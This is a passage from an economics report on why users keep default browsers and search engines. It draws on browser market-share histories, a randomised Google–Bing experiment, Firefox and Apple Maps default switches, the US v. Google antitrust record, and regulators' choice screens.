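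On these estimates, most people who kept an old version did so because they hadn't looked for a new one, not because they had rejected it or were put off by the download. The estimates call for some caution because the paper is a draft that its authors call incomplete, and people who answer online surveys about the web are hardly typical. The 96 per cent also does not apply to a choice between brands. Moving to a newer version of the same browser is an easy decision, whereas a Navigator user who learned about Internet Explorer would have had more reasons not to switch.

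The 2005 paper's finding about brands is more relevant here, and it agrees with the comparison between internet providers. Neither study randomly assigned browsers to people. Computer makers may have preferred to ship the browser their customers wanted, although Microsoft's contracts left them little freedom to do so after 1996. Distribution very likely gave Internet Explorer a large share of its users once its quality was close to Navigator's. It is much less certain how much of that came from its being the default and how much from Navigator's absence.

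### How Internet Explorer lost its lead

Internet Explorer had almost no competition by 2002, when non-Microsoft browsers had a combined worldwide share of 3.4 per cent, according to *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (Iansiti, 2007), a report filed in the same antitrust case. Their share rose to 17.0 per cent by 2006, mostly because of Firefox, a free browser that volunteers and staff at the Mozilla project developed from Netscape's published code and released in November 2004. Other counts also found that Internet Explorer lost share, from 90 per cent in 2004 to 85 per cent at the end of 2005 in ClickZ's *The Browser Wars of 2005*, and to 83 per cent in June 2006 in Redmond Channel Partner's *Firefox Use Rises as IE Falls* (2006).

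Google released Chrome in September 2008. Tamary and Feitelson report that Firefox had taken up to 30 per cent of the market by the end of 2009, and that Chrome then overtook both Firefox and Internet Explorer. Different companies produced the figures below by different methods, so only the large changes mean much.

| Date | Internet Explorer | Largest rival | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | about 5% | Navigator, over 80% | Microsoft |
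| August 1998 | 49% | Navigator, 48% | AdKnowledge |
| August 1999 | 76% | – | Windrum, a researcher |
| End of 2005 | 85% | – | NetApplications |
| June 2006 | 83% | Mozilla's browsers, nearly 13% | OneStat |
| January 2015 | 21% | Chrome, 52% | StatCounter |

Microsoft shipped Internet Explorer with Windows throughout this period, so being pre-installed was not enough to keep its users. They left partly because Microsoft neglected the browser, releasing no major new version between 2001 and 2006. Even so, at the end of those five years Internet Explorer still had more than four fifths of the market. This was only partly because it was the default. Many web developers had also built their sites around Internet Explorer's own extensions to the web's standard code, so some pages might not work properly in another browser.

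Tamary and Feitelson tested whether Chrome was better than Firefox and Internet Explorer. They ran every version of the three browsers released between mid-2008 and the end of 2013 through eight tests of speed and compliance with web standards, using two identical computers, one with 32-bit Windows and the other with 64-bit. Chrome led throughout the period on five of the tests. Internet Explorer was fastest on one, a test of JavaScript speed, but only in the later years. Chrome never came last on any test.

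Tamary and Feitelson also compared when each browser introduced 25 features. Chrome was clearly first with six, Firefox with five and Internet Explorer with none. Internet Explorer was clearly last with 13. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the 254 people who rated the features came from Reddit and from computer science groups at two Israeli universities. They also cared more about the features on which Chrome had lagged than about those it had introduced first. Tamary and Feitelson conclude only that Chrome's rise is consistent with it being technically better, and they don't rule out a large contribution from Google's brand and marketing.

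Google advertised Chrome on its home page, one of the most visited pages on the web. It also distributed Chrome through the installers for popular free programs, including Adobe's Flash Player. The box to install Chrome was already ticked, so people who clicked through without reading got a new browser. Chrome therefore did not overtake a pre-installed browser through active choice alone, though it is unclear how many people got Chrome this way or how many of them kept using it.

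The size of Internet Explorer's fall also depends on how one counts. In January 2015 StatCounter gave Chrome 52 per cent and Internet Explorer 21, while Net Market Share gave Chrome 23 per cent and Internet Explorer 58. StatCounter counted page views on about 3 million websites. Net Market Share used only about 40,000 sites, tried to count people instead of pages, and adjusted for each country's total traffic. Tamary and Feitelson trust StatCounter more because of its larger sample. But some of the disagreement could arise because heavy users of the web had moved to Chrome while light users had stayed with the browser that came with their computer. That would fit the survey evidence from the 1990s that people who spent more time online learned about new versions sooner.

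In 2015 Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge as the default browser for Windows. According to StatCounter, ten years later Edge had well under a fifth of desktop browsing worldwide and Chrome had well over half. Even if nobody would use Edge without its default status, the default effect would be no larger than Edge's present share. Allowing for Macs and other computers that don't run Windows, default status probably accounts for no more than about a quarter of browsing on Windows machines. A similar calculation for AOL's subscribers in 1998 would have given a limit of 87 per cent, which is too high to rule out much.

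Edge's record also shows that quality can't fully explain Chrome's lead. Since 2020 Edge has been based on Chromium, the same open-source code as Chrome, and the two now handle most web pages in much the same way. Yet most Windows users still install Chrome. Many have bookmarks and passwords stored in it or use it on their phones, and some may simply be used to it. People who chose a browser for its speed can evidently stay with it after the difference in speed has gone, even when a new computer comes with a different default.

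### Safari on iPhones and Macs

In the early 2020s, Safari accounted for roughly nine tenths of browsing on iPhones in Britain. Its share is much lower on Macs, where it is also the pre-installed default but many people use Chrome. This difference suggests that being the default is not the only reason people use Safari on iPhones.

Apple has restricted browsers far more tightly on the iPhone than on the Mac. iPhone owners could not change their default browser until September 2020, whereas Mac owners have long been able to.

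Apple has also limited how much rival browsers on the iPhone can differ from Safari. Every browser has an engine, the part that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, and the engine largely determines how fast pages run and which web features work. Apple has required browsers on the iPhone, though never on the Mac, to use its own engine, WebKit. Chrome for the iPhone has therefore been Google's menus and features on top of the same engine as Safari. Apple has allowed other engines in the European Union since March 2024, but a company using one must build and maintain a separate version of its browser for that market.

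Chrome beat Internet Explorer mostly on tests of the browser engine, such as how quickly it ran code and how well it supported new standards. If Windows had had a rule like Apple's engine rule, Chrome would have had to use Internet Explorer's engine and would have lost nearly all of those advantages. An iPhone owner who finds little difference between Safari and Chrome may be right, but partly because Apple has prevented Chrome from being better.

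Safari's iPhone users therefore include at least three groups. Some prefer Safari, perhaps because it shares passwords and open tabs with their other Apple devices, and would install it if it didn't come with the phone. Others would happily use whichever browser was preset. The rest might have switched to a competitor if Apple had allowed that browser a better engine, or had let users make it the default sooner. The default effect explains only the second group's use of Safari. Apple has reasons to want all three groups to stay, including the money Google pays it to be Safari's default search engine.

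The change in 2020 can't separate these groups. Apple let iPhone users change their default browser but left Safari as the default. Comparing Safari's share before and after would therefore show how many people had wanted to switch but couldn't. It would not show how many would use Safari if new iPhones came with Chrome as the default. The difference in Safari's share between iPhones and Macs is also a poor measure of the effect of Apple's restrictions, because people use the devices differently. They do more of their work on a Mac and may want the browser they have on an office PC, while on a phone they use apps for many things they would do in a browser on a computer.

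Mozilla, which has an interest in the matter because it makes Firefox, argues in *Five Walled Gardens* (2022) that operating systems are holding independent browsers back. The history of Windows gives that argument some support, since Firefox and Chrome could win users there largely because Microsoft let people install a complete rival browser and make it their default. Even so, Internet Explorer took roughly ten years after Firefox's release to fall to about a fifth of desktop browsing, although it was plainly out of date for the first few of those years. A pre-installed browser can keep most of its users for years after better ones appear, but not indefinitely if people are free to switch. Safari has lasted longer on the iPhone, but it hasn't faced the same competition, so its survival is weak evidence that defaults persist for longer on phones than on computers.

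## Why people keep a default: evidence from search engines

Safari's share of iPhone browsing shows how many people stay with a default, but not why. A simpler settings menu should help people switch if the current one confuses them, but it will change almost nothing if they have never tried an alternative and assume it is worse. Search engines are a good test of these explanations because they are free, a computer user can change the default in a few clicks, and economists have run a randomised experiment designed to separate the causes.

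### Four causes and what each predicts

A switching cost is the time, effort or money needed to change from one option to another. People incur it once, but they benefit from a better product for as long as they use it. If this cost is what keeps people on a default, those who strongly prefer a rival will switch anyway, while those who slightly prefer it will stay. Walking people through the settings should then be enough to get those with a slight preference to switch.

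Inattentive people don't consider switching, so even a strong preference for a rival may have no effect. They will probably keep the default until something prompts them to consider a change, and a direct question should be enough. In *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, Vásquez Duque (2025) distinguishes inattention from procrastination, in which people know they could switch but keep putting it off. He thinks legal scholars have too often treated them as the same thing.

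Some people keep a default because they see it as a recommendation. According to *Default pull*, an experimental paper on defaults and preferences, people facing an unfamiliar decision may take the default as guidance. The effect should be largest among people who know little about the options and trust the company that chose for them. Asking these people directly to choose might not change their choice, since they think someone better informed has already compared the products.

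People may also have wrong beliefs about an alternative they have never tried. A search engine is an experience good, a product whose quality people learn only by using it. Someone who has used only Google for years may think Bing is much worse than it is, and would turn it down even if they were paying full attention and switching took no effort. Asking this person to choose won't lead them to Bing, but a trial might. If it does, they should keep using Bing once they are free to choose again.

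None of the four applies to people who know the alternatives and like the default better. They would pick it under any arrangement.

### A model of who switches

Allcott and colleagues built three of these causes into a model of how people choose between Google and Bing. Time runs in two-week periods. A user who is paying attention switches from the default to the alternative if

Δζ̃ + Δχ > σ(1 − δ)

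The first term, Δζ̃, is how much better the user believes the alternative is in general. It is negative for Google users considering Bing. The second, Δχ, is the user's personal taste for the alternative. On the right-hand side, σ is the one-off cost of changing the setting and δ is the weight the user gives to the next fortnight relative to this one, so σ(1 − δ) spreads the cost over all the time the user expects to benefit. If the one-off cost is $2 and δ is 0.998, equivalent to discounting the future by about 5 per cent a year, the cost is only 0.4 cents a fortnight, and even a faint preference would outweigh it.

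People who have never tried the alternative choose based on their belief about its quality, which may be too low. After using it for one period, they know its true quality, ζ*, and base their later choices on that.

A fraction φ of users never pay attention, so they keep the default whatever they would prefer. Each of the others reconsiders with probability π in any given fortnight. In the long run, the alternative's share is

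share = (1 − φ) × S(Δζ̃ − σ(1 − δ))

where S is the proportion of people who would choose the alternative, given its perceived advantage after subtracting the switching cost. Google can therefore have a high share for four reasons. It may really be better, people may underrate Bing, switching may be costly, or many people may never think about it.

The model has no separate term for implied endorsement, the belief that Chrome comes with Google because Google is better. Any such belief is counted as part of people's low opinion of Bing. The researchers can measure that opinion, but not whether the default caused it. More than half of their participants gave the browser's default as a reason for using their search engine, an answer equally consistent with endorsement, inattention and convenience.

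The model also assumes that people feel certain about Bing's quality even when they are wrong, so nobody tries it out of curiosity.

### What the experiment found

The researchers recruited participants in March and April 2024 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys. Of the 2,354 people who installed the browser extension, 1,461 kept it for two months and met the other conditions for the analysis, such as making at least ten searches beforehand. About 96 per cent of them used Google. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2024) set out the design and main analyses in *Pre-Analysis Plan* before collecting the data, which left less room to pick favourable results afterwards. They had hoped for a final sample of about 2,000.

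The table shows Bing's share of searches among people who began as Google users. It includes those who turned down the offer of payment.

| What the researchers did | Bing's share during the payment period | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | no payment | about 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days | 73% | about 40% |
| Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, followed by active choice | 60% | 22% |

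In the active-choice group, the researchers took people to their search settings, asked which engine they wanted and helped them to set it. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users, about two people out of 149, chose Bing. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample is small, but a true rate much above 5 per cent is unlikely. The procedure removed both the effort of switching and inattention, so neither can explain much of why existing users stay with Google. Field evidence is consistent with this. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that European intervention on defaults reduced Google's share by less than 1 percentage point.

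Bing users behaved differently, with 14 per cent moving to Google when asked to choose. The group had only 32 people, so four or five people switched. The result fits the idea that some users of Edge, Microsoft's browser, preferred Google but had never changed the default setting.

#### Paying people to try Bing

When people were offered money to use Bing for two weeks, its share rose to 31 per cent among those offered $1, 64 per cent at $10 and 74 per cent at $25. Many Google users are evidently close to indifferent between the two search engines, while others would not give up Google even for $25.

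After the two weeks, the researchers asked everyone in these groups to make an active choice, with no further payment. Of the people who had switched for $10, 33 per cent kept Bing. They had been willing to try it, so the figure would probably be lower for Google users in general. A fairer comparison includes everyone who received an offer, whether or not they took it. Bing ended with 22 per cent of searches in that group and 2.5 per cent in the active-choice group. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, and both groups had made an active choice, so the gap of nearly 20 points is the effect of being offered money to try Bing.

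Participants also rated the two engines on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to +2 (Bing is a lot better). Among those who accepted $10, the average began at −1.4 and rose by 0.5 after two weeks with Bing. When the researchers later asked people why they had kept Bing, 66 per cent said that it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent that they had got used to it; people could give both answers. Only the first answer suggests that Google users had been wrong about Bing, since getting used to a product can make it more pleasant without correcting any mistake. The distinction matters more for explaining people's behaviour than for predicting it, because Allcott and colleagues got almost the same market shares when they reran their model with habit in place of learning.

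It is also unclear what people learned. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page of Bing, so that the worst came first. Two weeks with normal Bing had raised people's ratings of its links by about 0.3 points, and the reversal lowered them by 0.4, so Google users had expected Bing's links to be nearly as bad as the reversed ones. Yet the reversal reduced Bing's share by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true reduction could be zero or as much as 9 points. Removing most of Bing's advertisements didn't detectably increase its share.

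Bing users who tried Google for two weeks did not become keener on it. Google's share among them was 16 per cent afterwards, compared with 18 per cent among Bing users who had only made an active choice. The groups were very small, but the result makes sense because nearly everyone already knows what Google is like.

#### Changing the default and leaving people alone

Participants offered $10 to use Bing for two days received no reminder or further choice when the time was up. Nearly half of those who switched were still using Bing two months later. In the exit survey, 42 per cent of those who stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent said they preferred Bing.

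From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of users are persistently inattentive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 20 to 41. The rest have an 82 per cent chance of reconsidering their choice in any fortnight. The estimated switching cost is 0.4 cents a fortnight, the same as in the $2 example above.

A rough calculation suggests that the survey answers and the estimate agree. Of every 100 people who switched, 46 were still using Bing after two months. If 34 of the 100 never reconsidered, the other 12 who stayed came from the 66 who did, so about 18 per cent of those who reconsidered chose Bing. The exit survey gives nearly the same number, because 38 per cent of 46 is also about 18.

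The near-zero estimate of switching cost deserves more caution. It comes mainly from comparing the active-choice group with the control group, and hardly anyone in either wanted to leave Google. The researchers had also just shown the two-day group where the setting was, and someone who has never opened that menu might find switching harder. "Persistently" here means for two months, so the data can't distinguish people who never reconsider from people who do so once a year. That difference would matter a great deal over the life of a computer.

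### Why defaults do more for the less popular product

It may seem odd that a third of users are inattentive and yet asking them to choose changes almost nothing. A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose 10 per cent of people prefer product B and 90 per cent prefer A. Whichever they prefer, 34 per cent never reconsider their default, and switching costs nothing. If A is the default, B gets only the attentive people who prefer it:

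0.66 × 10 = 6.6 per cent

If B is the default, it keeps everyone who prefers it and also gets the inattentive people who would rather have A:

10 + 0.34 × 90 = 40.6 per cent

The default effect is 34 points, the difference between B's share when B is the default and its share when A is. This is exactly the share of people who are inattentive. Under active choice, B would get 10 per cent. Compared with that, making A the default lowers B's share by only 3.4 points, while making B the default raises it by 30.6. The first effect is small because most inattentive people prefer A and would have chosen it anyway.

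Experience with B makes the effect larger. The model's estimates for Chrome users imply that about 3 per cent would choose Bing without having tried it and about 18 per cent after trying it. With Bing as the default, its share would be

18 + 0.34 × 82 = 45.9 per cent

which matches the 45.8 per cent in the researchers' own simulation. With Google as the default, Bing has 1.3 per cent of Chrome users. The default effect is therefore about 44 or 45 points, of which inattention accounts for 34 and experience for roughly 10.

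This differs in emphasis from Allcott and colleagues, who stress that Google's default position stops people from learning about Bing. The two views are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Wrong beliefs matter far more than inattention in explaining why Google users don't choose Bing when asked, but inattention matters most in predicting what would happen if Bing were preset instead.

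### What other rules would do

The researchers adjusted the mix of Chrome and Edge users to match the American desktop market, then used the model to simulate several rules for that market. Consumer surplus is the value in money that people get from their search engines, estimated from the payments they accepted or refused.

| Rule | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus per person per year |
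|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Active choice in both Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Bing as the default in both browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| No switching cost, inattention or wrong beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

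Requiring an active choice in both browsers would slightly raise Google's share, because more Edge users would switch to Google than Chrome users would switch to Bing. It would also give users nearly all the benefit the researchers think is possible. In this model, today's defaults are worst for Edge users who would prefer Google. That finding depends on 65 Bing users, so it is much less certain than the results for Chrome.

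Making Bing the default everywhere would cost users about $73 each per year. The loss would fall almost entirely on the roughly 28 per cent of Chrome users who would prefer Google but never switch back, at about $300 a year each. It seems unlikely that so many people would put up with a loss of that size for years without noticing. The model assumes that people with strong preferences are no more likely to pay attention than people with weak ones. If they are more likely to, the true loss and Bing's gain would both be smaller.

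Allcott and colleagues consider a version of this objection, in which people ignore the choice only when little is at stake. They reject it because too many people in the two-day group stayed with Bing, including many who should have had good reason to leave. Their $73 estimate is also conservative in one respect, because they cap the value anyone places on having Google instead of Bing at $25 a fortnight. Raising that cap to $50 increases the average loss to $110 a year. The $73 is better treated as a sign that the loss could be large than as a measurement of it.

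The delayed choice screen would lower Google's market share by 15 percentage points and leave consumer surplus almost unchanged. People would use Bing for two weeks and then have to choose a search engine, so even inattentive people who prefer Google would return to it. The researchers admit that this would be hard to put into practice. The simulation also assumes that people who would have refused to try Bing would respond like those who agreed, but some of them may be less open to changing their minds.

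Data sharing has almost no effect in the simulations. The researchers estimate that if Bing had Google's data, people would click on its top result 24.8 per cent of the time instead of 23.5 per cent. Most Google users wouldn't notice the improvement because they don't use Bing. The researchers consider this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

In the January 2025 version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues reported slightly different estimates: 40 points for the effect of making Bing the default, $70.92 for the loss and 16.7 points for the effect of the delayed choice screen. They used these earlier results in their summary for ProMarket, a website about competition policy.

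### Who took part, and the researchers' ties

The share of people who stayed with Bing after trying it may be higher in this sample than it would be among the general public, because the participants were paid survey-takers. Microsoft gives Bing users rewards worth up to $10 a month, and 66 per cent of the Bing users in the sample named rewards as a reason for using it. People who fill in surveys for a few dollars are probably more interested in these rewards than most.

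The researchers also excluded anyone who used more than one browser on their computer, which removed 970 of 3,966 potential participants, about a quarter. These people would have been among the most likely to know the alternatives already. A critique published by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that people regularly use several search services and override defaults that don't suit them. On this view, default effects depend on how hard a decision is and how much there is to learn, so no single rate of inattention applies everywhere. The experiment can't settle that dispute because it left out many of the people the critique describes. Including them would probably have lowered the estimates of both inattention and wrong beliefs.

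The authors have disclosed ties to both Google and Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for Google. Microsoft also supplied the Bing search records behind the data-sharing estimates, but had no right to review the paper. The results don't all favor one company either, since Google can cite the active-choice group and Microsoft can cite the people who liked Bing after trying it.

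### The trivia experiments

Omar Vásquez Duque, a legal scholar, had earlier reached some of the same conclusions using a much shorter task, which he describes in an article for ProMarket. Participants searched online for the answers to trivia questions and could earn a bonus for correct answers. He asked half of them to choose a search engine and gave the other half a default they could change. He also ran a version with weather apps, expecting people to have weaker preferences about those.

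His measure compares an option's use when it is the default with its use when people must choose, not with its use when a rival is the default. On this measure, being the default raised use by close to 50 percentage points for every search engine except Google, and by around 30 for weather apps. It did not raise Google's use, because most people chose Google when they had to choose and most people kept it when they were assigned to it. We would expect this pattern from the worked example above.

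*The Anticompetitive Stickiness of Default Applications*, by Vásquez Duque, reports an experiment with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks. Those assigned to Bing or Yahoo tended to try it before moving to Google. Trying Bing substantially raised people's opinion of it, but trying Yahoo had no clear effect, even though the two used the same search algorithm. Vásquez Duque suggests that a default may last only if people already think it is a decent product. As in the experiment with Bing's reversed rankings, people's opinions of a search engine seem to have depended on more than the quality of its links.

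Each participant answered at most five questions per application, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether default effects last. Vásquez Duque expects the effects to be smaller in real life, where switching is more worth the time. They could just as plausibly be larger, because his participants were concentrating on a search task with money at stake, whereas people at home may not think about their search engine at all. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which recorded ordinary searching, Bing still had about 40 per cent of the two-day group's searches at the end.

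In the law review article *Monopolization by Exploiting People's Inertia*, Vásquez Duque argues that Google's share mostly reflects what people want, a situation he calls deliberate defaulting. Part of his evidence is that Google told the Australian competition regulator it handles 91 per cent of searches on Windows computers, although Microsoft's own browsers use Bing by default. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figure partly reflects people's choice of browser. Many Windows users have installed Chrome, where Google is the default. Among Edge users in the American experiment, only about 27 per cent mainly used Google.

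The active-choice results are better evidence for his view, because nearly all Google users chose Google when asked directly. But many of them hardly knew the alternative. Preference does explain most of Google's share, since Google keeps about three quarters of the desktop market in the simulation that removes every obstacle. The other 13 percentage points of its current share depend on people not trying Bing or not thinking about it.

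### The missing evidence from iPhones

People may find it harder to change a search engine on a phone than on a computer, and may be less aware of which one they are using. Kartikeya Kandula, Shaanan Cohney and Jonathan Mayer designed *Competition by Design* partly to test this. Their experiment has fifteen groups, six on computers and nine on iPhones. On the iPhone, participants run a small program, built with Apple's Shortcuts feature, that changes their default search engine. The researchers then check participants' exported Safari history to see which engine they used afterward.

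Several of the iPhone groups would help to separate the four causes. One group gets DuckDuckGo, which promotes itself on privacy, as the new default. Another is told about DuckDuckGo and encouraged to switch, which tests whether reading about a product corrects people's beliefs as well as using it does. Three groups pick from a list of search engines, and for one of these the list leaves out Google. If people in that group keep their second choice once they can switch back, the reason could be either inattention or a better opinion of the new engine. The researchers should be able to tell which, because participants rate the engines at the start and again after a delay.

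The three researchers were still collecting data when they described the study in September 2025, and they do not appear to have published results since. There is still no comparable experimental estimate of how much a search default matters on a phone.

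## What happened when defaults were switched or replaced by a choice

Evidence on defaults also comes from changes that companies and regulators have made outside experiments, sometimes on phones. These changes reached millions of people who hadn't volunteered for a study. But nobody assigned the changes at random, and most happened alongside something else that could have affected what people used.

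Much of the evidence on commercial switches comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case in which the American government accused Google of illegally protecting its search monopoly by paying to be the default. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Both sides agreed that defaults matter but disagreed about how much. Trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice quote a Google filing accepting that the default search engine "receives additional search volume".

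### Firefox's switch to Yahoo and back

In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in Firefox, and Yahoo agreed to pay at least $375 million a year for the position. Google's share of Firefox searches quickly fell from 80–90 per cent to 60–70 per cent, while Yahoo's rose from around 10 per cent to 30 per cent. Google won back some searches over the next three years, but its share never went above 70 per cent. When Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017, Google recovered its old share and Yahoo's fell.

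The default effect was therefore about 20 percentage points. This is one of the cleaner cases because Google's share jumped each time Mozilla changed the setting, in opposite directions, which a gradual change in people's tastes wouldn't explain. However, between the two changes Yahoo made its results pages worse by adding more advertisements to cover its payments to Mozilla, which probably drove some people back to Google.

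Twenty points is about half the effect Allcott and colleagues simulated for making Bing the default in every American desktop browser. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) suggests why Firefox might understate the usual effect. No device sold in the United States has Firefox as its preset browser, so its users have already made the effort to replace a default. They also use it almost entirely on computers, where changing a setting is easier than on a phone.

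Mozilla has also run its own tests, usually when its search contract was coming up for renewal. It switched some users to a different search engine and recorded how much of their searching stayed with the new engine.

| Year | New default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bing | 42% of searches on day 12, later 20–35% |
| 2016 | Yahoo | 16.5% of searches |
| 2017 | Bing | 52.3% of searches after 14 days |
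| 2021–22 | Bing | 64.5% of users kept the setting |

The last test covered 0.5 per cent of Firefox's desktop users. About 26 per cent of them changed back to Google and 9 per cent chose something else. Most did so quickly, with 23 per cent of users switching on the first day and only about 12 per cent switching later. People seem to have either noticed the change at once or not minded it much.

The 64.5 per cent who kept Bing accounted for far fewer searches than the people who went back to Google. Heavy users probably notice a new search engine sooner and care more about it. Some people who left the setting alone may also have started going directly to Google's website. The default therefore looks more influential when measured by settings than by searches, which matters to a company that earns money from each search.

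### Bing on Windows computers

Bing handles about 80 per cent of the searches made in Edge, where it is the default. Mehta thought loyalty to Microsoft couldn't explain such a high figure and treated it as evidence of the power of defaults. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because many Windows users who prefer Google install Chrome, and the figure leaves out the searches they make there.

Comparing all the searches on each kind of computer avoids this problem. *Direct Testimony of Prof. Michael D. Whinston* (2023), given as expert evidence for the government, does this with American data for 2021.

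| Computer | Search default in the pre-installed browser | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows PCs | Bing | 76% | 18% |
| Macs | Google | 92% | 2% |

Bing's share is 16 points higher on Windows than on Macs. These figures include people who installed another browser, so they measure the default's effect when users are free to get around it. Whinston also calculated the gap as a share of the Mac searches that go through the default, and found that Bing would take 46 per cent of those searches from Google. Both calculations assume that Mac owners would behave like Windows users if they had the same default. People who paid extra to avoid Windows may also be less inclined to use Bing, in which case the true effect is smaller.

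Google's position on Windows also shows that a popular product can lead without being the default. According to the District Court, Google already had about 80 per cent of searches on Windows computers when it launched Chrome in 2008, and its share has stayed near that level. Chrome therefore can't have created Google's lead there. Judge Mehta attributed the lead to Google's quality and brand, which he thought had weakened the effect of Microsoft's defaults.

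### Apple's replacement of Google Maps

In September 2012, an iPhone software update switched the default maps app from one that used Google's maps to Apple Maps. The new app had serious errors, for which Apple publicly apologised, but people used it anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice cites testimony that Google Maps usage on iPhones fell 60 per cent from its peak while its usage on Android phones was growing.

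A year later, 35 million American iPhone owners were using Apple Maps and 6 million were using the Google Maps app, according to MacRumors' *Apple Maps Significantly More Popular Than All Other iOS Mapping Apps* (2013). The figures came from the research company comScore and the Guardian, because neither Apple nor Google published its own. Computerworld's *Once-pilloried Apple Maps gets the last laugh* (2013) reported that nearly six in ten American iPhone owners used Apple Maps.

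Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called this the best case study of the power of defaults, but Apple did much more than change a default. It removed the Google-based app, and Google had no replacement in the App Store until December. Even then, iPhone owners could not make Google's app their default, so tapping an address still opened Apple Maps. Apple also improved its maps during the year. The case shows that a company can move most of its customers to a worse product if it removes the old one and locks the default. A company that only changed the default, and let people change it back, would probably move fewer.

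### What Google expected to lose without Safari

This difference matters because Google used the maps case to forecast what would happen if Apple gave Safari's search default to a competitor. In 2016, Google estimated that it would recover 30 per cent of what it stood to lose on iPhones and 70 per cent on Macs. A 2020 forecast put the loss at 60 to 80 per cent of Google's iPhone searches.

The companies relied on forecasts like these in negotiations worth billions of dollars, but Google based its iPhone estimate on Apple Maps and its Mac estimate on Firefox's switch to Yahoo, so the forecasts are not independent of the two cases already described. Mike Roszak, the Google finance executive who led the work, testified that he didn't know of any better data. The iPhone estimate in particular assumes that people would respond to a search default they can change in the same way as to a maps app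 they couldn't replace as the default.

Google had limited direct evidence from iPhones. In a 2015 study, its researchers secretly changed the search engine on 26 people's iPhones from Google to Bing, and 12 of them didn't notice. Participants were interested in switching back, though not urgently, and could do so fairly easily. In a 2020 study, more than half of American iPhone users were unsure which search engine Safari used. Both results suggest that many people would stay with a new default through inattention, but 26 people are too few to estimate how many.

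Whinston combined the companies' forecasts with the Firefox data to estimate that 33 per cent of all American searches would move to other search engines if Google lost every default it pays for. Those defaults handled about 50 per cent of searches, so he assumed that two thirds of those searches would follow the default. That is possible, but the estimate relies partly on Apple Maps and is probably too high for the same reason.

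### What the payments to Apple prove

Google paid its partners $26.3 billion in 2021 for search distribution. According to the court, Google paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022. Hovenkamp gives the same figure for 2021.

Whinston used the payments to work out the least that Google could have expected to lose without the default. Under the contract, Apple received 36 per cent of Google's advertising revenue from searches in Safari. Suppose Google earns R from those searches, pays Apple a share s of it, and would lose a share L if a competitor became the default. With the contract Google keeps (1 − s)R, and without it (1 − L)R. The contract makes financial sense only if

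L ≥ s

so Google must have expected to lose at least 36 per cent of the revenue.

This holds only if Google was paying just for the searches that the default brings. The contract also required Apple to keep Safari's search suggestions substantially as they were in 2016. Those suggestions can send people straight to a website without a Google search. The payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. In 2018 Apple estimated that doing so would lose it more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years, even if it kept 80 per cent of searches. If Google was paying partly to keep Apple out of search, it might have agreed to 36 per cent while expecting to lose much less than that to Bing.

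Google's payments to Apple are good evidence that Google thought the Safari default was worth a lot of money, but they don't show how many people would have stayed with Bing if it had been the default. Google was then paying Apple 33.75 per cent of its revenue from Safari, and it calculated that Microsoft would have to pay 122 per cent of Bing's to match that. This implies that Google expected Bing to earn only about 28 cents in Safari for every dollar Google earned there. Part of the gap would come from people leaving Bing, and part from Bing earning less on each search.

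### Google's reply that its partners chose the better product

In its May 2026 appeal, Google argues that it prevailed "fair and square" and that there is no evidence its partners would have chosen a competitor without the disputed agreements, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*. In October, it was still arguing that it won these contracts on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

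The trial record supports this reply. Microsoft offered Apple 90 per cent of Bing's revenue from Safari, then all of it, and at one point offered to sell Apple Bing itself. Eddy Cue, who led Apple's negotiations, testified that no price would have been enough, because Bing was worse and switching was risky. Apple's own tests in 2021 found Google's results more relevant than Bing's everywhere except in desktop Safari. Mehta also called Google the best search engine.

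Apple asked Google for looser terms three times, and Google refused each time. In 2007 Apple wanted to put a search choice screen in the Windows version of Safari. In 2009 and 2012 it asked to keep receiving a share of revenue without having to make Google the default. Judge Mehta concluded that there was no real competition for the contracts, since no other search engine could earn enough to replace what Google paid.

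Even if Google is right about why its partners chose it, that doesn't settle how much defaults affect users. Apple may have picked the search engine most iPhone owners would have wanted, but many of them might still have used Bing if Apple had made it the default. Mozilla, for example, went back to Google because its arrangement with Yahoo had worked out badly, yet about 20 per cent of Firefox searches moved to Yahoo when it became the default and moved back when Google replaced it.

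### Choice screens for search in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Regulators have usually tried to weaken a default by giving someone a choice, not by making a competitor the default. Decarolis and colleagues studied three such attempts, all aimed at Google on Android phones. They compared changes in Google's share of mobile searches in each place with changes in countries where no regulator had intervened.

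| Place | What changed | Whom it reached | Fall in Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area (EEA) | Choice screen during set-up | Buyers of new Android devices | under 1 point |
| Russia | Choice screen with Google, Yandex and Mail.ru | All Android users | over 10 points |
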